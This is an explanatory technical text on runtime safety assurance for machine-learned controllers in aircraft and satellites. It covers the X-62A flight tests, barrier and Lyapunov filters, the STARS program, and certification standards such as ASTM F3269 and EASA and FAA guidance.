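The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight control software. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 test flights in December 2022 in which learned agents flew the aircraft. The agents fought simulated opponents, some in dogfights and others at longer range. Engineers could swap agents in minutes and fly an updated agent within hours.

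In 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against a real opponent, a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights in all, including these dogfights. (DARPA is the US military's agency for advanced research.) The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in 1.1 seconds. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent but never needed to during the dogfights. Kohler does not report how often the aircraft's automatic protection intervened.

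That protection, a system of *safety trips*, dates from the late 1990s. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the system monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that during a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better".

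Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues say the trips may monitor quantities such as airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip, roll rate, load factor, and the position and speed of the control surfaces. The limits confine experiments to a region inside the F-16's full flight envelope, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. The trips and the pilot together form a switching filter, with the pilot as the backup controller. The filter needs no model of the learned agent, and engineers can replace the agent without changing the trips. But the trips, like the basic Simplex rule, do not make the aircraft converge to a goal.

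Limits on the aircraft's own condition also cannot keep it from hitting another aircraft or leaving the test range. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues therefore analysed a hypothetical test, Have Leash, in which a neural network brings a wingman into formation behind a crewed leader. A barrier filter would keep the aircraft apart and inside the range, the safety trips would protect the flight envelope, and a safety pilot would monitor both. The thresholds must be nested so that the barrier filter acts before a trip fires. Otherwise the pilot would suddenly have to take control as a collision developed.

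In the Guardrails flights of September 2024, the barrier filter supervised a human pilot on the X-62A. Singletary and colleagues chose a 180-degree turn at constant height as the backup manoeuvre. The backup's share of the blended command is

λ = e^(−βh),

where β is a tuning constant and h is the smallest safety margin predicted along the backup manoeuvre. With β = 1, the backup's share is 14 per cent at h = 2 and 90 per cent at h = 0.1. At h = 0 the backup has full control. This mixing rule needs neither an optimiser nor the slopes of h.

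The proof assumes that the aircraft is a point mass in still air that responds to roll and load commands with a simple lag. The real aircraft's response was more complicated, so although the filter held the commanded load between 0.2 and 4 g, the measured load overshot these limits by fractions of a g. When the pilot kept pushing towards the minimum height, the aircraft stayed above it but bobbed up and down as λ fluctuated. Singletary and colleagues could have damped this motion by giving the backup more authority, but they chose to leave more with the pilot.

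Learned agents have since moved to standard fighters. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying a converted fleet F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control, and the conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The Air Force Test Center describes the HAVE HOLIDAYS project on the X-62A, which tested an outside company's agent and improved safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within user-set limits.

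### Learned satellite controllers

The Air Force Research Laboratory's three-year Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS) program combined learned controllers with runtime filters from the start. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes controllers trained by reinforcement learning to dock with another satellite or to fly around and inspect it. Some command only thrust, while others also control orientation. In the inspection task, a point on the target counts as inspected only if it is in view and sunlit.

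The filters enforce 14 constraints. The inspecting satellite must not collide with its target, approach too fast, point sensitive instruments at the Sun, overheat or run down its battery. It also must not drift into the target if its thrusters fail. A barrier filter handles most of the constraints together, and a switching filter handles those that the team could not express as barrier conditions, such as a limit on total fuel use.

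A satellite can use certain elliptical paths around its target as a backup, because it can coast along them without using fuel or hitting the target. In the model, such a path is a forward invariant set that needs no working controller, and a fixed-wing aircraft has no equivalent.

The program also produced something closer to a stability proof when the team worked with researchers at Stanford to verify a small network for docking in two dimensions. They proved that the satellite would eventually dock from anywhere in a bounded region and would never dock above a safe speed. The proof covers both convergence and safety, but it was done before flight and applies to only one network, so retraining would invalidate it. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs are still limited to networks with few inputs and outputs and to fairly simple dynamics.

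Testing went as far as hardware on the ground:

- In one laboratory, drones flew scaled-down satellite trajectories under the learned controllers and barrier filters. With real position measurements in the loop, they stayed on task and within the constraints.
- At the Georgia Institute of Technology, a filter kept a sensor on a test platform from pointing into a forbidden cone. A person with a joystick took the place of the unverified controller.
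- On commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, the networks and most filter configurations always took well under 2 milliseconds per decision. The team considered this fast enough for control at up to 10 hertz.

STARS evaluated its controllers for a hypothetical mission, and Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues report no test in orbit. Spacecraft in service have a cruder override called "safe mode". After a fault, it points the solar panels at the Sun and tries to contact the ground.

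STARS lets operators switch constraints on and off, change their values and reorder their priorities during a mission. This is useful when plans change, but it would complicate approval because evidence for one set of constraints is of little use for another. An applicant would have to verify the filter for every permitted combination or restrict operators to a few verified ones.

### What standards and regulators ask for

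Flight testing alone cannot establish the reliability that airliners need. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues cite the commercial aviation standard for catastrophic failures, a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. To support that rate with 95 per cent confidence, a fleet would have to fly about three billion hours without such a failure, equivalent to about 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. Any change to the learned controller could mean starting the test hours again from zero.

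Runtime assurance lets engineers verify the override instead of the learned controller. ASTM International's standard F3269 sets out this approach. The 2017 version covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. The standard calls the unverified part the *complex function* and surrounds it with a component that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions, and a switch that selects which command reaches the aircraft. These surrounding parts need the level of assurance appropriate to the hazard, but the complex function can have less. The designer must show that the monitor detects trouble early enough for the recovery to work.

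F3269 does not prescribe the monitor's mathematics, so the monitor could use a decrease test, a barrier test or a simple limit on bank angle. Even if a developer follows F3269, the aviation authority must still accept the standard as a way of meeting the rules for the aircraft in question.

Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. Under its guidance, applicants should define the conditions in which the learned component will operate, then monitor whether its inputs stay within those conditions and its outputs stay within acceptable bounds. Where some risk remains, the paper allows for a conventional backup that takes over. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more detailed specifications for trustworthy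 AI.

The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It treats assuring systems that stop learning before they enter service as a different problem from assuring those that continue to learn in operation. The roadmap sets out plans and does not specify how an applicant can gain approval. Applicants need to check for later revisions.

Breaking Defense (2024) reported that in military aviation, too, James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, saw no existing path to flight certification for an aircraft under machine-learning control. The X-62A could fly anyway because it is a research aircraft with a safety pilot. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues still listed certification over the whole life of a learning-enabled system as a research challenge.

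### What a Lyapunov filter would have to demonstrate

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a neural network that holds a drone's position, with a Lyapunov filter as the safety monitor. The main advantage of such an override is that engineers can change the controller it supervises without verifying the override again, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

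To justify the Lyapunov function V, the manufacturer would need a proof that at every state in the approved region, some command within the motors' real limits passes the filter's test. If a program produced the proof, the certification authority would want evidence that the program is reliable. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires engineers to qualify a tool when they rely on its output without checking it separately. Machine-checkable proofs would help, because a small checker could then confirm what a large verifier had found.

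A neural V raises a further difficulty because it puts a learned component inside the monitor. Its weights are fixed and its arithmetic is repeatable, so a proof can cover it completely. However, engineers cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement the way they trace code in ordinary flight software. A quadratic V would be much easier to justify, even if it certified a smaller region.

The evidence would have to include a bound on how far the drone's real motion can differ from the model's prediction, for every permitted payload, wind and battery condition. To prevent load overshoots like those on the X-62A, Singletary and colleagues suggest a larger margin or a more detailed model of the response. For the drone, either remedy would need test data from near the edge of the approved region.

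F3269 assumes that a recovery function exists, but a projection filter has no separate one. It computes each correction from the same V and model as the test, so if either is wrong, the correction may be wrong too. A separate backup controller would address this, provided that it still works after the faults that are likely to trigger it. For example, a backup that returns a drone to hover is of little use if the drone has lost a motor.

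The longest run time observed in a test, such as the STARS figure, is useful evidence but not an upper bound. Certification would need a worst-case time for the whole chain from sensor to actuator. This is easier to establish with the projection formula than with an optimiser, because the formula takes the same few operations every time.

**Independence from the learned part.** As in Simplex, faults in the network must not corrupt or delay the filter. Engineers can run the filter on a separate processor or in a protected partition to prevent this. Faults in shared sensors are harder to guard against. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues list the loss of satellite navigation among the scenarios that could lead to a collision or carry an aircraft out of its permitted airspace. If the network and the filter use the same faulty position data, separate processors do not help, so the filter needs another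 position source or a reliable way to detect the fault.

Training can also create a hidden dependence between the Lyapunov function V and the policy. Cirrincione and Fagiolini trained the two together and advised retraining V whenever the task changed. Each new V would need a new proof, so the manufacturer would lose the main advantage of a separate override. Fixing V before training the policy would preserve that advantage.

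Even with all this evidence, the filter might intervene too often to be acceptable. Fighter pilots tolerate Auto GCAS because it acts only when a crash is imminent, whereas Cirrincione and Fagiolini's filter corrected 36 per cent of the commands to a seven-joint arm. A Lyapunov filter therefore suits tasks with a steady goal, such as hovering or keeping station beside a satellite, better than a flight with detours and changing destinations. The manufacturer of a delivery drone could apply the decrease test only during the final hover and rely on a barrier test on the way there. The approval would then also have to cover the handover between the two tests, including cases where the drone arrives too fast or too far off course to be inside V's proven region.
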